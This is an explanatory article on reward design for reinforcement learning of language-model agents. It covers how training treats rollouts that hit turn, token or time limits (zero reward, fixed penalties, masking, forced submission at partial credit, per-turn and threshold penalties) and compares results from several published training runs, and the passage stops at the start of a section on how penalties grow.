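# Penalties for exceeding turn and context limits in reinforcement learning of language-model agents

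## What limits do language-model agents train under, and how does a penalty act on them?

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task by alternating its own messages or tool calls with replies from an environment or a user. Developers train many such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task repeatedly, a program scores each attempt, and training shifts the model towards behavior that scored well. To keep attempts from running indefinitely, developers cap the number of exchanges, the amount of text, or both. When an attempt hits the cap, they can give it a score of zero, subtract an extra penalty, give credit for the work done so far, or exclude the attempt from training. Because the agent learns from the score, this choice affects how it responds to the cap as well as how it does the task.

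### The agent loop

Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, trained coding agents that receive a repository of source code and a bug report, and must submit a patch, a file listing their changes to the code. The model cannot open or edit files itself, so a surrounding program, the harness, runs the commands the model writes and returns their output. For example, the agent might search for a function mentioned in the bug report, and the harness returns the matching lines. The agent then opens a file, edits it, runs a test, reads the error message and edits again. Each of these exchanges is a turn, which consists of one message or action by the agent and the reply it receives. Some papers call it a step.

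The agent's last action is to submit its work. In Tang and colleagues' set-up, one tool writes the changes to a patch file and a separate command submits it. The harness then applies the patch to a fresh copy of the repository and runs the tests, giving a reward of 1 if the patch passes and 0 if it does not. If the agent never issues the final command, it has submitted nothing, even if it has repaired the bug.

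The model's only record of earlier turns is text, which it rereads at every turn. This history includes its own messages and all the command output, and it keeps growing. The context window is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can read at once, counting its own output and everything returned to it.

A rollout is one complete attempt by the agent, recorded for training. A limit is the maximum number of turns, tokens or tool calls in a rollout, and truncation means stopping a rollout at the limit before the agent has finished. An overrun is a rollout that exceeds its limit or is truncated. Tang and colleagues count a rollout as truncated if it exceeds either the turn limit or the context limit. A submission on the final turn still counts as complete.

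### Why rollouts have limits

One reason for these limits is memory. While a model generates text, the GPU stores intermediate results for every token so far, so a longer rollout takes up more memory. According to *WAR* (2026), which describes a system for scheduling rollouts, the memory used by a single request can start small and grow to tens of gigabytes. The system must then run fewer rollouts at once, or delete one rollout's stored results and recompute them later.

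The few longest rollouts also hold up all the others. *Pacemaker* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) timed coding agents during training. In one group of eight rollouts of the same task, seven finished within 148 seconds and the eighth took 470. The training method compares rollouts within a group, so it could use none of the eight until the last reward came in. Slow groups delayed the batch in the same way. Of its 64 groups, 48 were complete after 314 seconds, and the remaining 16 took until 501. In *Heddle* (2026), the longest agent rollout took more than four times the median time. *TIDE* (2026) reports that idle and half-used GPUs waste 17–40% of GPU hours in each training step, though one of its two datasets consists of mathematics problems, which usually call for a single long answer.

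A limit caps that wait and saves money on turns that achieve little. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested a range of fixed turn limits on two benchmarks of tool-using tasks. Success rose with the limit and then levelled off at a point that depended on the task, while the cost kept growing with the length of the rollouts. They also cite earlier reports that agents allowed many turns early in training drift into redundant actions.

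The point at which performance levels off is partly a matter of judgement. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) trained a small model on text-adventure quests that take a perfect player four steps. The trained agent succeeded 55% of the time with a limit of 6 steps, 73% with 8, 80% with 12 and 88% with 16. They describe performance as saturating beyond 8 steps, but success rose another 15 percentage points between limits of 8 and 16. Some of that rise may come from having more moves, since the model's success rate before training also rose, from 5% to 17%.

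Turns and tokens need separate limits because an agent can run out of one with plenty of the other left. Sixty short commands with one-line replies use many turns but very little context, while a single command that prints a long log can fill a large part of the context in one turn. A token limit bounds memory, and a turn limit bounds the number of times the harness must run something. Neither bounds time well, because one slow test suite can take longer than fifty quick searches, so some developers also add a time limit.

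### Typical settings

The limits in published work span several orders of magnitude. At the small end, *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allowed up to 5 turns and 10 actions on puzzles and a simulated shopping site. An agent there could take several actions in one turn, which is another reason to check whether a paper's limit applies to turns or actions. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) set limits of 10 turns for programming problems and database queries, 24 for function calling, and 70 for finding a path across a grid.

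Repairing real software takes more turns and context. In their October 2026 study, Tang and colleagues trained with at most 60 turns and 64K tokens of context. The average rollout in their plain training run took 52 turns and about 32K tokens, which is 87% of the turn limit but only half of the token limit.

Agents that build whole repositories from a written specification are at the high end of the range. In *QwenGyre*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 2.4-trillion-parameter model at Alibaba with 700K tokens per rollout. Rollouts on such tasks last hours and involve hundreds of interactions. This total can exceed the model's context window because the harness condenses old history when the window fills up and then continues the rollout.

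Training limits are often tighter than evaluation limits. Tang and colleagues evaluated the same agents with 150 turns and 128K tokens, two and a half times the turns and twice the context allowed in training. They set tighter limits in training mostly to save compute. Training collects several rollouts of every task for every update, nearly 17,000 in their plain run, whereas evaluation makes one attempt per task at a time and can leave the agent room to read, check and submit. They also cite work in which shorter rollouts made reinforcement learning more stable.

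A penalty at turn 60 trains the agent for a 60-turn limit, but the deployed agent may have 150 turns. What an agent learns under one limit may not carry over to another, though the evidence for this comes from training under a loose limit and testing under a tighter one. Zhu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the grid task with the full 70 turns. With 70 turns at test time, it solved 72.4% of the tasks in at least one of eight tries, against 61.6% for the original model. With a quarter of the turns, it lost that advantage and solved 28.7%, against 30.3% for the original. Neither study isolates whether habits learned under a tight limit help or hurt under a loose one.

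### How a score changes the model

The most common training method in this literature is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for models that write a single answer to a mathematics problem. Later work, including *RAGEN*, applies the same formula to whole multi-turn rollouts.

Training samples a group of *G* rollouts of the same task from the current model and gives each one a reward, $R_1$ to $R_G$. It then computes an advantage for each rollout, a number that expresses how much better or worse the rollout scored than its group:

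$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model so that tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage become less likely. A clipping rule damps changes that would move a token's probability too far at once. As Wang and Ammanabrolu explain, training ignores the text that the environment returned, since the agent did not write it.

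Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the agent finds the faulty line on turn 5 and then wastes forty turns, a low score makes both the good search and the wasted turns less likely. A single low score doesn't identify which turn caused it, but its effect on the good search partly averages out over many rollouts, because the same search also appears in successful attempts.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO. It keeps the subtraction and drops the division by the standard deviation, which rescales a penalty along with every other difference in the group:

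$$\tilde{A}_i = R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)$$

Dr. GRPO also removes the division of each rollout's contribution by its length. In the original GRPO objective, this division means that a low score has less effect on each token of a long rollout. If two failed rollouts have the same advantage, but the agent wrote 5,000 tokens in one and 30,000 in the other, each token in the longer rollout gets a sixth of the weight in the update. Overruns tend to be among the longest rollouts in their group, so the division particularly weakens the correction for them.

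Liu and colleagues tested the change on a small model writing single answers to mathematics problems, not on agents. Under GRPO, the answers kept getting longer even after the reward began rising more slowly. Wrong answers were substantially shorter under Dr. GRPO. Tang and colleagues, who trained agents, also subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

In what follows, the task reward is the part of the reward that depends only on whether the agent did the task, and the penalty is the part subtracted for an overrun or for the resources the agent used. Suppose eight rollouts of the bug-fixing task produce three passing patches, four wrong patches and one overrun. The table uses the simpler formula to give the advantage of each outcome when the overrun scores 0, like any other failure, and when the designer subtracts 0.5 from that score.

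| Outcome | Advantage if an overrun scores 0 | Advantage if an overrun scores −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Passing patch (3 rollouts) | +0.625 | +0.6875 |
| Wrong patch (4 rollouts) | −0.375 | −0.3125 |
| Overrun (1 rollout) | −0.375 | −0.8125 |

In the middle column, training treats the overrun and the wrong patch the same way. In the right-hand column, it discourages the overrun more than twice as strongly. The values for the other seven rollouts also change, because the penalty lowers the mean that training compares them against.

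A penalty therefore affects training only when rollouts in the same group score differently. If all eight rollouts overrun and score −0.5, the mean is −0.5, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the penalty. Suppose instead that five rollouts submit wrong patches, which score 0, and the other three overrun. The mean is then −0.1875, so the wrong patches have an advantage of +0.1875, and training makes them more likely.

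This last case may not be rare. In Tang and colleagues' plain training run, all eight rollouts failed in 51% of the groups. The reward was either 1 or 0, so those groups provided no training signal. With an extra penalty for overruns, any of those groups that contained both overruns and failures within the limit would have trained the agent only to finish within the limit.

### Enforced, stated and rewarded limits

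The word "limit" covers three different arrangements, and a paper can have any of them without the others.

The harness enforces a limit of, say, 60 turns by stopping the rollout at turn 60, whether or not the agent has been told the limit. The agent could in principle count its turns from its history, but the history doesn't show what the limit is.

A limit stated to the agent, either in the prompt or in messages during the rollout, is usually called a budget. The harness may give the total, the number of turns left, or only a reminder. For instance, some of the added tools and messages in Tang and colleagues' harness prompt the agent to reserve a few turns for checking and submitting.

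A rewarded limit is part of the scoring, so exceeding it lowers the agent's reward. The reduction can be an explicit penalty, like the 0.5 above, or it can result from enforcement alone. For example, Zhang and colleagues stop a rollout at the turn limit and give it a reward of 0. This removes the whole task reward from a rollout that would have succeeded two turns later, but makes no difference to one that would have failed anyway.

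Zhu and colleagues' BudgetMix combines all three. It draws a random turn limit for each group of rollouts, from a tenth of the full allowance up to all of it. The prompt states the total and the turns remaining, and a rollout that exceeds the limit without finishing gets zero. Because the limit varies between groups, the agent can't rely on always rushing and has a reason to use the number in its prompt. *QwenGyre* also enforces a time limit through its harness, but after a timeout an evaluator grades the work that exists, and the grade does not depend on elapsed time, length or how the rollout ended.

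These differences affect what an experiment can show. If an agent finishes sooner after training with a limit that was enforced but never stated to it, it may have learned to hurry in general. To show that the agent manages a budget, researchers need to tell it the limit, and preferably vary that limit. If the harness still cuts off rollouts during the test, none can exceed the limit, regardless of what the agent has learned.

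### Useless looping or nearly finished work

Two rollouts of the bug-fixing task might both hit the limit at turn 60. In one, the agent has repeated the same failing search for thirty turns. In the other, it has found the fault, written a correct fix, and is running one last test before submitting. The harness records no patch and a reward of 0 for both. A penalty for overruns lowers both rewards further, and training then discourages the careful debugging in the second rollout as strongly as the looping in the first.

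A rollout's length alone is a poor guide to how well the agent is working. In Tang and colleagues' plain run, failed rollouts averaged about 35,000 tokens and successful ones about 24,600. Long rollouts failed more often, but the two averages cover different mixes of tasks, and hard tasks plausibly take longer even when the agent works well. Shorter rollouts don't necessarily mean better learning either. When a second model gave the agent hints that nearly revealed the answer, the agent's training rollouts used 41% fewer tokens, but the resulting agent did worse once the hints were removed.

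An agent also uses turns to check its work. In the same plain run, the agent averaged 2.87 tests per rollout early in the first pass through the tasks and 1.58 early in the second. This is only one training run, and the cause of the drop is unknown. But an agent that is short of turns can save some by testing less, and a penalty for exceeding the limit adds to the incentive to do so.

Wang and colleagues, whose *QwenGyre* rollouts last for hours, point out that giving every unfinished attempt the same failure reward hides differences in progress. In their runs with a 122-billion-parameter model, about 6% of rollouts hit the harness's time limit. The 2.4-trillion-parameter model timed out more often, even with a longer limit. A flat penalty needs only a counter or a clock, but to distinguish a nearly finished repository from an abandoned one, developers have to build a way to grade incomplete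 work and run it on every rollout that stops early.

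## What is done with an attempt that hits the limit?

The four main ways to treat an attempt that hits the limit are to give it zero reward, give it a fixed negative reward, mask it (leave it out of the training update), or force a submission (grade whatever work exists when the agent is stopped). The choice determines how hitting the limit ranks against submitting a wrong answer on time, and whether a nearly finished attempt is treated differently from a useless one.

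Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the bug-fixing task. Two end with a passing patch and three with a wrong one. The other three hit the turn limit. In one of them, the repository contains a correct fix that the agent never submitted, and in the other two the agent keeps repeating the same failing search. The table shows the advantage of each outcome, which is its reward minus the group mean, under the four treatments.

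| Outcome | Zero reward | Fixed reward of −0.5 | Masking | Forced submission at half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing patch submitted (2 rollouts) | +0.75 | +0.94 | +0.75 | +0.69 |
| Wrong patch submitted (3 rollouts) | −0.25 | −0.06 | −0.25 | −0.31 |
| Overrun with a correct fix in place (1 rollout) | −0.25 | −0.56 | 0 | +0.19 |
| Overrun while looping (2 rollouts) | −0.25 | −0.56 | 0 | −0.31 |

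In the masking column, an overrun still counts as a zero in the group mean. Designers can also leave the overrun out of the mean, which changes the other values.

### Zero reward

An attempt that hits the limit scores zero by default, because the agent has submitted no patch to test. Zhang and colleagues use this scoring, as do Zhu and colleagues in their BudgetMix method.

A reward of zero at the limit gives the agent a reason to submit a fix that works, since an unsubmitted one earns nothing. It doesn't encourage the agent to submit a patch that will probably fail, because a wrong patch also earns zero. However, a stuck agent loses nothing by running on to the limit, while the developer pays for the extra turns.

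The treatment is least appropriate for the rollout with a correct but unsubmitted fix. Its advantage in the table is −0.25, the same as for the looping rollouts. A few correct but unsubmitted fixes do little harm, but if they are common, training keeps discouraging good debugging.

### A fixed negative reward

A negative reward makes hitting the limit worse than an ordinary failure. Zheng, McKee and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks*, used one to train SUMER, a 7-billion-parameter agent that answers questions about a long conversation between two people by searching its log. The prompt states a limit of 20 turns, and the agent finishes by calling a tool that submits its answer. A second language model then judges the answer. A correct answer gets up to 1, depending on how closely its wording matches the reference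 answer, and a wrong one gets 0. If the agent never submits an answer, it gets −1. This penalty was meant to teach the agent to recognize when it had enough information and stop searching.

The −1 also encourages guessing. In a group with the same make-up as the one above, with two correct answers, three wrong ones and three rollouts with no answer, the mean is −0.125 even if both correct answers earn the full 1. Each wrong answer then has an advantage of +0.125, so training makes wrong answers more likely even though the group contains correct ones. This may be acceptable early in training on short factual questions. Once nearly every rollout ends in an answer, the −1 rarely appears and the rollouts differ only in the quality of their answers.

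SUMER seems to have reached that stage. Its mean training reward rose from about 0 to about 0.8 over 400 updates. An answer scores at most 1 and a missing answer scores −1, so at a mean of 0.8, at most a tenth of the rollouts ended without an answer. Judged accuracy on nine conversations that the agent had not trained on rose from 48.6% to 66.8%. Zheng and colleagues also experimented with removing parts of the search tool, but they kept the −1 in all of those experiments, so it is unknown how much the penalty contributed to the improvement.

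Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, chose −0.5 for a different reason. They trained tool-using agents to handle risky requests safely, with at most four turns per conversation. For each task, a language model writes a rubric that lists checks on the agent's choice of tools, the inputs it gives them, its final response and its helpfulness. A rollout that runs out of tokens before the agent finishes leaves too little to score reliably against the rubric, so it gets a flat −0.5.

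Completed rollouts, however, can score lower than that. If *p* is the weighted share of the checks that a rollout passes, its rubric score is roughly

$$R_{\text{rubric}} = 2p - 1$$

which runs from −1 to 1. A completed rollout that passes less than a quarter of its checks therefore scores below an incomplete one. Loye and colleagues subtract a further 0.6 if the final response comes without any written reasoning, and in that case the threshold rises to 55%.

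SUMER treats failing to finish as the worst outcome, whereas RUBAS penalizes a bad finish more. RUBAS's order is defensible for safety training, since an agent that ran out of tokens has usually done less harm than one that deleted a user's files. But its flat score for unfinished attempts ignores any harmful tool call the agent made before the cut-off. An agent likely to fail most of its checks would also score higher by writing until it hits the limit. This incentive follows from the formula, but Loye and colleagues did not observe it.

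Their experiments do show that a fixed penalty can't make up for a weak task reward. One comparison method also gave incomplete rollouts −0.5, but scored completed ones only as safe (+1) or unsafe (−1). This method failed with all three random seeds on GLM-4.7-Flash, one of the three models they trained, and the resulting agent repeated text or stopped calling tools. A second comparison method, which gave incomplete rollouts zero, failed on that model in the same way, but training with the full rubric did not.

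### Masking

The argument for masking is that an overrun is too weak a sign of the work's quality to be worth learning from. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced a set of changes to GRPO, makes this argument for models that write a single long answer to a mathematics problem, not for agents. Its basic reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an answer cut off by the length limit. The same sound reasoning can thus earn 1 if it fits within the limit and −1 if it runs slightly over. The reward then depends partly on length rather than validity, which gives the model contradictory signals about whether its reasoning was good.

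To test this, the DAPO team masked truncated answers and left the rest of GRPO unchanged. A 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 30 to 36, and training became more stable. Further changes, including a penalty that grows with length, brought the score to 50.

An agent can run out of turns in the middle of sound work, just as a proof can be cut off before it is finished. But a truncated coding rollout leaves behind a repository that the harness can test, whereas a truncated proof has no final answer to check.

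Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-o3*, give the mask in a form that covers turns as well as context. Their agent answers questions about long videos by requesting closer views of selected segments. They took the mask from Mini-o3, an earlier agent that uses tools to inspect images. It is

$$M_i = \mathbb{1}\{|o_i| \le C_{\text{context}}\} \cdot \mathbb{1}\{\operatorname{turn}(o_i) \le C_{\text{turn}}\}, \qquad A'_i = M_i \, A_i$$

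Here $|o_i|$ is the length of rollout *i* in tokens, $\operatorname{turn}(o_i)$ is its number of turns, and the two *C*s are the limits. Each indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so breaking either limit sets the advantage to zero.

Zeng and colleagues calculate the advantages before they apply the mask, so overruns still count in the group's mean and standard deviation. Suppose five rollouts succeed with a reward of 1 and three overrun with a reward of 0. The mean is 0.625, so each success has an advantage of +0.375 (before dividing by the standard deviation), and training makes it more likely. If the overruns were also left out of the mean, all five successes would have an advantage of zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. Keeping the overruns in the mean therefore still gives the model some incentive to finish.

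Masking the overruns cancels their own update but can leave their influence on the rest of the group, which a designer might expect the mask to remove. If the overruns had a reward of −0.5 and five other rollouts ended in wrong answers, the wrong answers would still have a positive advantage.

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, as a coding agent on about 4,500 software tasks. It masked every rollout that reached the maximum context or number of turns, or took more than 20 minutes to generate. After 200 updates, the agent solved 42% of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bug reports, up from 23%.

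The first argument concerns accidental success. An agent may write a correct patch within ten turns without realizing it, then edit unrelated files until it hits the limit. If the code still passes the tests and the rollout earns a reward, training reinforces the aimless editing along with the fix. In a comparison on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, the filter prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. The argument about accidental success is a reason to avoid giving full credit for unfinished work, but it does not show that masking is better than a reward of zero, which would also avoid giving that credit.

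Their second reason is that the agent began to write less in each turn and take more turns, which they consider a better use of its effort. The evidence is a single run with the filter on, so the change might have happened without the filter.

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, warn against discarding over-length rollouts. They trained a 72-billion-parameter coding agent and found that these rollouts often came from repetitive loops. Discarding them removes the examples that would teach the agent not to loop, so loops can become more frequent as training goes on. They also point out that filtering skews the training data, which should be a fair sample of the current model's behavior. They give no figures for either effect, and they used a penalty that grows with the number of turns instead.

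The table at the start of this section shows a related problem. Under masking, a wrong patch has an advantage of −0.25 and an overrun has 0, so on a task that the agent will probably fail, training discourages submitting a patch but not running out of turns. Masking therefore removes the direct pressure against looping into the limit, though indirect pressure may remain. Training still makes successful, completed rollouts more likely, which leaves less probability for everything else, including loops. Zeng and colleagues also give a smaller bonus for a correct answer that took more tool calls than a reference number.

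### Forced submission

Developers can measure how much useful work an overrun contains. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) did so in *SWE-Master* for a coding agent built on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They first fine-tuned the model on successful rollouts by stronger models, which brought it to 57.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and then began reinforcement learning.

Early in that second stage, about 20% of the rollouts hit a limit. The agent often kept writing and changing unit tests without ever submitting, so it got zero. When the team later tested the code from these rollouts, about 24.3% of them had already solved the task, or roughly one in twenty of all early rollouts. Song and colleagues attribute the failure to submit to a lack of confidence, which led the agent to keep re-checking a finished fix, and to tests so strict that the agent's own correct patch could not pass them.

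They report that average reward fell under this scheme and that training eventually collapsed. As a remedy, they had the harness submit the current state of the repository whenever a limit stopped the agent, and paid half the usual reward if the tests passed:

$$R = \begin{cases} r_{\text{outcome}} & \text{if the agent submitted} \\ \alpha \, r_{\text{outcome}} & \text{if a turn, token or time limit stopped it} \end{cases} \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

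Here $r_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 if the patch passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0$, an attempt that hits the limit gets zero reward. With $\alpha = 1$, an unsubmitted fix gets the same reward as a submitted one, so the agent has no incentive to submit. *QwenGyre* is close to $\alpha = 1$, since its evaluator grades unfinished repositories without a deduction.

This is the only one of the four treatments that separates the two kinds of overrun in the table. The correct fix gets an advantage of +0.19, while the looping rollouts get −0.31, the same as a wrong patch. The agent has no incentive to submit a wrong patch to avoid a penalty, because a failure earns zero either way.

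However, half credit doesn't always discourage overruns. Song and colleagues compare each rollout with the average of the others in its group of four. Suppose one rollout submits a passing patch, one overruns with a passing patch and two fail. The overrun scores 0.5 and the others average 0.33, so training makes the overrun more likely, including its failure to submit. If the other three had all submitted passing patches, their average would be 1 and training would discourage the overrun. Half credit therefore discourages overruns on tasks the agent usually solves but can reinforce them on tasks where most attempts fail. This seems sensible, though it means the agent gets the least encouragement to submit on the hardest tasks.

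With this reward, training was stable, and the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 57.8% to 61.4%. A 4-billion-parameter version rose from 27.6% to 33.4%. Half credit did not reduce the number of turns. In evaluation, with up to 150 turns, the agent averaged 111, compared with about 94 before reinforcement learning, and its rollouts most often took between 120 and 140. It used the additional turns to run commands and edit code.

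Forced submission requires something to grade. A repository can be tested after any turn, but a search agent that has not answered has usually produced nothing to grade, so Zheng and colleagues had fewer choices than Song and colleagues. Forced submission also revives Together AI's worry about accidental success, because the harness rewards a passing repository whether or not the agent had established that the bug was fixed. Giving half the reward limits that risk but does not remove it.

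### DeepSWE and SWE-Master side by side

Song and colleagues also trained their agent with DeepSWE's masking instead of half credit. The reward fell continuously and training collapsed, the opposite of what Together AI reported. Both teams trained coding agents of the same size, but their setups differed in many other ways.

| | DeepSWE | SWE-Master |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-32B; masking comparison on Qwen3-14B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
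| Starting point | No fine-tuning on demonstrations; 23% on SWE-bench Verified | Fine-tuned on demonstrations; 57.8% on SWE-bench Verified |
| Tasks | About 4,500 from one collection, R2E-Gym | A mix from R2E-Gym, SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench |
| Training limits | 20 minutes of generation; turn and context limits not stated | 150 turns, 108K tokens and 90 minutes |
| Rollouts per task | 8 | 4 |
| Alternative to masking | No filter | Forced submission at half credit |
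| Effect of masking | Prevented or delayed collapse | Falling reward, then collapse |

Each team showed that one recipe was more stable than one alternative, but the alternatives differed. Together AI's explanation implies that, without the filter, an attempt that exceeded the limit could earn the full reward if its code passed. Song and colleagues compared masking with half credit. Switching from masking to half credit restores the negative advantage for looping rollouts and also rewards correct work that the agent never submitted, so their result does not show which change mattered.

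They write that training also collapsed with a plain zero reward, which discourages looping but gives no credit for an unsubmitted fix. If so, the credit for unfinished work probably did more to stabilize training than the pressure against loops. The evidence is weak, because they compare training curves only for masking and half credit, not for an unmasked zero.

Song and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in the starting models and the tasks. They describe R2E-Gym as relatively simple, whereas their agent began reinforcement learning after extensive fine-tuning on long and varied rollouts. Some of Together AI's unsuccessful experiments fit this explanation. Four fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-32B did not improve after 100 iterations of reinforcement learning. Training on SWE-Gym, which supplies part of SWE-Master's data mix, brought little improvement, often because no rollout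 in a group solved the task. Together AI does not attribute either failure to masking, so these experiments show only that its recipe is sensitive to the model and the tasks.

Masking may also have hurt the fine-tuned agent more because it could already fix many bugs, and nearly a quarter of its overruns contained a working patch. A model that starts at 23% probably produces fewer correct patches before running out of turns, though Together AI gives no comparable figure. Group size could add to the difference. If 20% of rollouts overrun at random, 59% of groups of four contain at least one overrun, and masking one leaves only three rollouts. Overruns are likely to cluster on hard tasks, so fewer groups would be affected, but each would lose more rollouts on average.

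Golubev and colleagues' point about loops is the most obvious explanation for the collapse, and it may be right, since Song and colleagues saw their agent looping before they changed the reward. But they don't report how often it looped under masking, and they present growing rollout length as a feature of the half-credit run. If masking had simply let loops multiply, one would expect rollouts to keep growing in the masked run instead.

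A developer choosing between the two can test a sample of attempts that hit the limit before training, to see how many contain correct work. If many do, masking and zero reward both waste that work. If almost none do, half credit will rarely be given and will behave much like zero reward.

### Container and server failures

Some rollouts end without a submission for reasons unrelated to the agent. Coding agents work inside containers, isolated copies of a software environment, and a container may fail to start because of a faulty disk or an overloaded machine. Many containers can fail at once. Each of DeepSWE's training iterations launched 512 containers, and the load from several parallel experiments crashed Docker, the software that manages the containers. The developers had to spread the containers over a larger cluster.

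Song and colleagues score overruns but mask container and server failures. An agent can make an overrun less likely by searching less or submitting sooner, so a low score for overruns can change its behavior. A low score for a disk failure, which the agent can't influence, would discourage whatever it happened to be doing at the time and add noise to the update.

These rollouts should stay out of the group mean too. Suppose three rollouts pass and a fourth never starts. The fourth has no tokens to discourage, but if it counts as a zero, the mean drops from 1 to 0.75, and each of the three successes gets a positive advantage it would not otherwise have had. Song and colleagues exclude container failures from both the reward calculation and the update.

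The line is less clear for failures that occur later. An agent can crash its own container with a command that uses up all the memory, and masking that rollout would hide a mistake the agent could learn to avoid. Penalizing a timeout carries the opposite risk, because the delay may come from a busy server rather than from a slow test suite that the agent ran. Song and colleagues treat a timeout as an overrun, with half credit for a passing patch, while Together AI masks it. Developers could separate the two causes if the harness recorded why each rollout stopped and how long it spent waiting for the server.

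## What forms can the penalty take?

If the only penalty is a fixed score for reaching the limit, an agent that finishes on turn 59 of 60 gets the same reward as one that finishes on turn 10. A designer who wants to encourage shorter attempts, or discourage the agent from getting close to the limit, needs a penalty that depends on how many turns or tokens the agent has used. The designer must decide when the penalty starts, how it grows, which rollouts it applies to, and whether to subtract it from the task reward or multiply the task reward by a factor below 1.

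### A charge for every turn

The oldest form starts at the first turn. Before language models, developers used reinforcement learning to train dialogue systems for jobs such as finding a restaurant over the phone. The system chose among a small set of moves, such as asking for a price range or confirming a cuisine. Typically each turn cost one point, and the system earned a larger bonus, often 20, if the user got what they had asked for:

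$$R = 20\,s - T$$

Here *s* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and *T* is the number of turns. A successful dialogue of eight turns scored 12, and a failed one scored −8. Because success added 20 points and each turn subtracted one, an extra turn was worth taking only if it raised the chance of success by more than five percentage points.

*PolarZero* (2025) measured the effect of a per-step penalty on an agent that is not a language model. The agent designs a component of an error-correcting code by building a matrix row by row. With a maximum of 250 steps and no penalty, it used about 240 on average. A penalty of 0.1 per step reduced the average to about 60, and a penalty of 1 gave nearly the same length. The paper warns that too large a penalty could lead the agent to use fewer steps but produce a worse design.

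In GRPO, the per-turn penalties add up to one number for the whole rollout, and the group comparison cancels any amount that all the rollouts share. If eight rollouts take 30 turns each, a penalty of 0.01 per turn lowers every score by 0.3 and leaves every advantage unchanged. If four take 20 turns and four take 40, the longer ones lose 0.2 more than the shorter ones, however many turns the task requires.

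### When the penalty starts

A threshold gives the agent a free allowance. *DAPO* places it close to the limit, for single long answers and not for agents. If *L* is the length of the answer in tokens, the penalty is

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & L \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - L}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < L \le L_{\max} \\[4pt] -1 & L > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

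The hard limit $L_{\max}$ is 20,480 tokens and the penalty zone $L_{\text{cache}}$ is 4,096 tokens wide, so the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens, or 80% of the limit. An answer of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the zone and loses 0.5. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, so the total for this answer is 0.5 if correct and −1.5 if wrong. An answer cut off by the limit counts as wrong and also loses a full point, for a total of −2.

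Adding this penalty raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 38 to 41. The team had already made two other changes, including masking, so the penalty's effect on its own is unknown.

Golubev and colleagues adapted the formula to coding agents by counting turns instead of tokens:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & T < L_{\text{thr}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{L_{\text{thr}} - T}{T_{\max} - L_{\text{thr}}} & T \ge L_{\text{thr}} \end{cases}$$

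The threshold $L_{\text{thr}}$ was 10 turns throughout. The maximum $T_{\max}$ was 40 turns in the first stage of training and 80 in the second.

| Turns used | Penalty with a maximum of 40 | Penalty with a maximum of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | −0.33 | −0.14 |
| 30 | −0.67 | −0.29 |
| 40 | −1 | −0.43 |
| 80 | not possible | −1 |

DAPO's penalty covers the last fifth of the allowed length, whereas this one covers three quarters of it in the first stage and seven eighths in the second. A coding agent can easily spend ten turns reading files and reproducing a bug before its first edit, so in practice the penalty is close to a fixed amount per turn. That amount is about 0.033 in the first stage and falls to about 0.014 in the second because the maximum doubles.

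In the second stage, the agent took more turns per rollout and submitted more often, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 35.7% to 39.0%. The lower penalty on turns may have contributed to the longer rollouts, but the second stage also doubled the context to 131K tokens and dropped the easiest tasks, and either change could lengthen rollouts on its own.

Because GRPO compares rollouts within a group, the exact threshold affects the advantages only in groups where some rollouts finish below it. If all ten rollouts of a task take between 20 and 40 turns, moving the threshold from 10 to 15 while keeping the same penalty per excess turn raises every score by the same amount and leaves the advantages unchanged.

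A single threshold also suits some tasks better than others. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) scales the threshold to the task. It trains tool-using agents on tasks with a known sequence of correct calls and allows up to 1.5 times that number of calls without penalty, so a task that needs four calls has an allowance of six. The penalty offsets another part of the reward, which is for covering all the required steps. Extra calls raise the chance of matching one of those steps, so without the penalty the agent would gain by calling tools indiscriminately. This approach requires a reference solution with a sensible number of calls. A bug report may come with a reference patch, but the patch doesn't show how many turns an agent should need to find it.

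Some designers also set a minimum number of tool calls. In the reward described in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), an agent that quits before reaching the minimum gets −0.1, while one that hits the step limit or runs out of time gets 0, the same as for a wrong solution. Running out of turns therefore scores better than quitting too early, which is the reverse of what a penalty for overruns would do. This makes sense if the developer worries more about agents that barely try than about the resources long attempts use.

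### How the penalty grows

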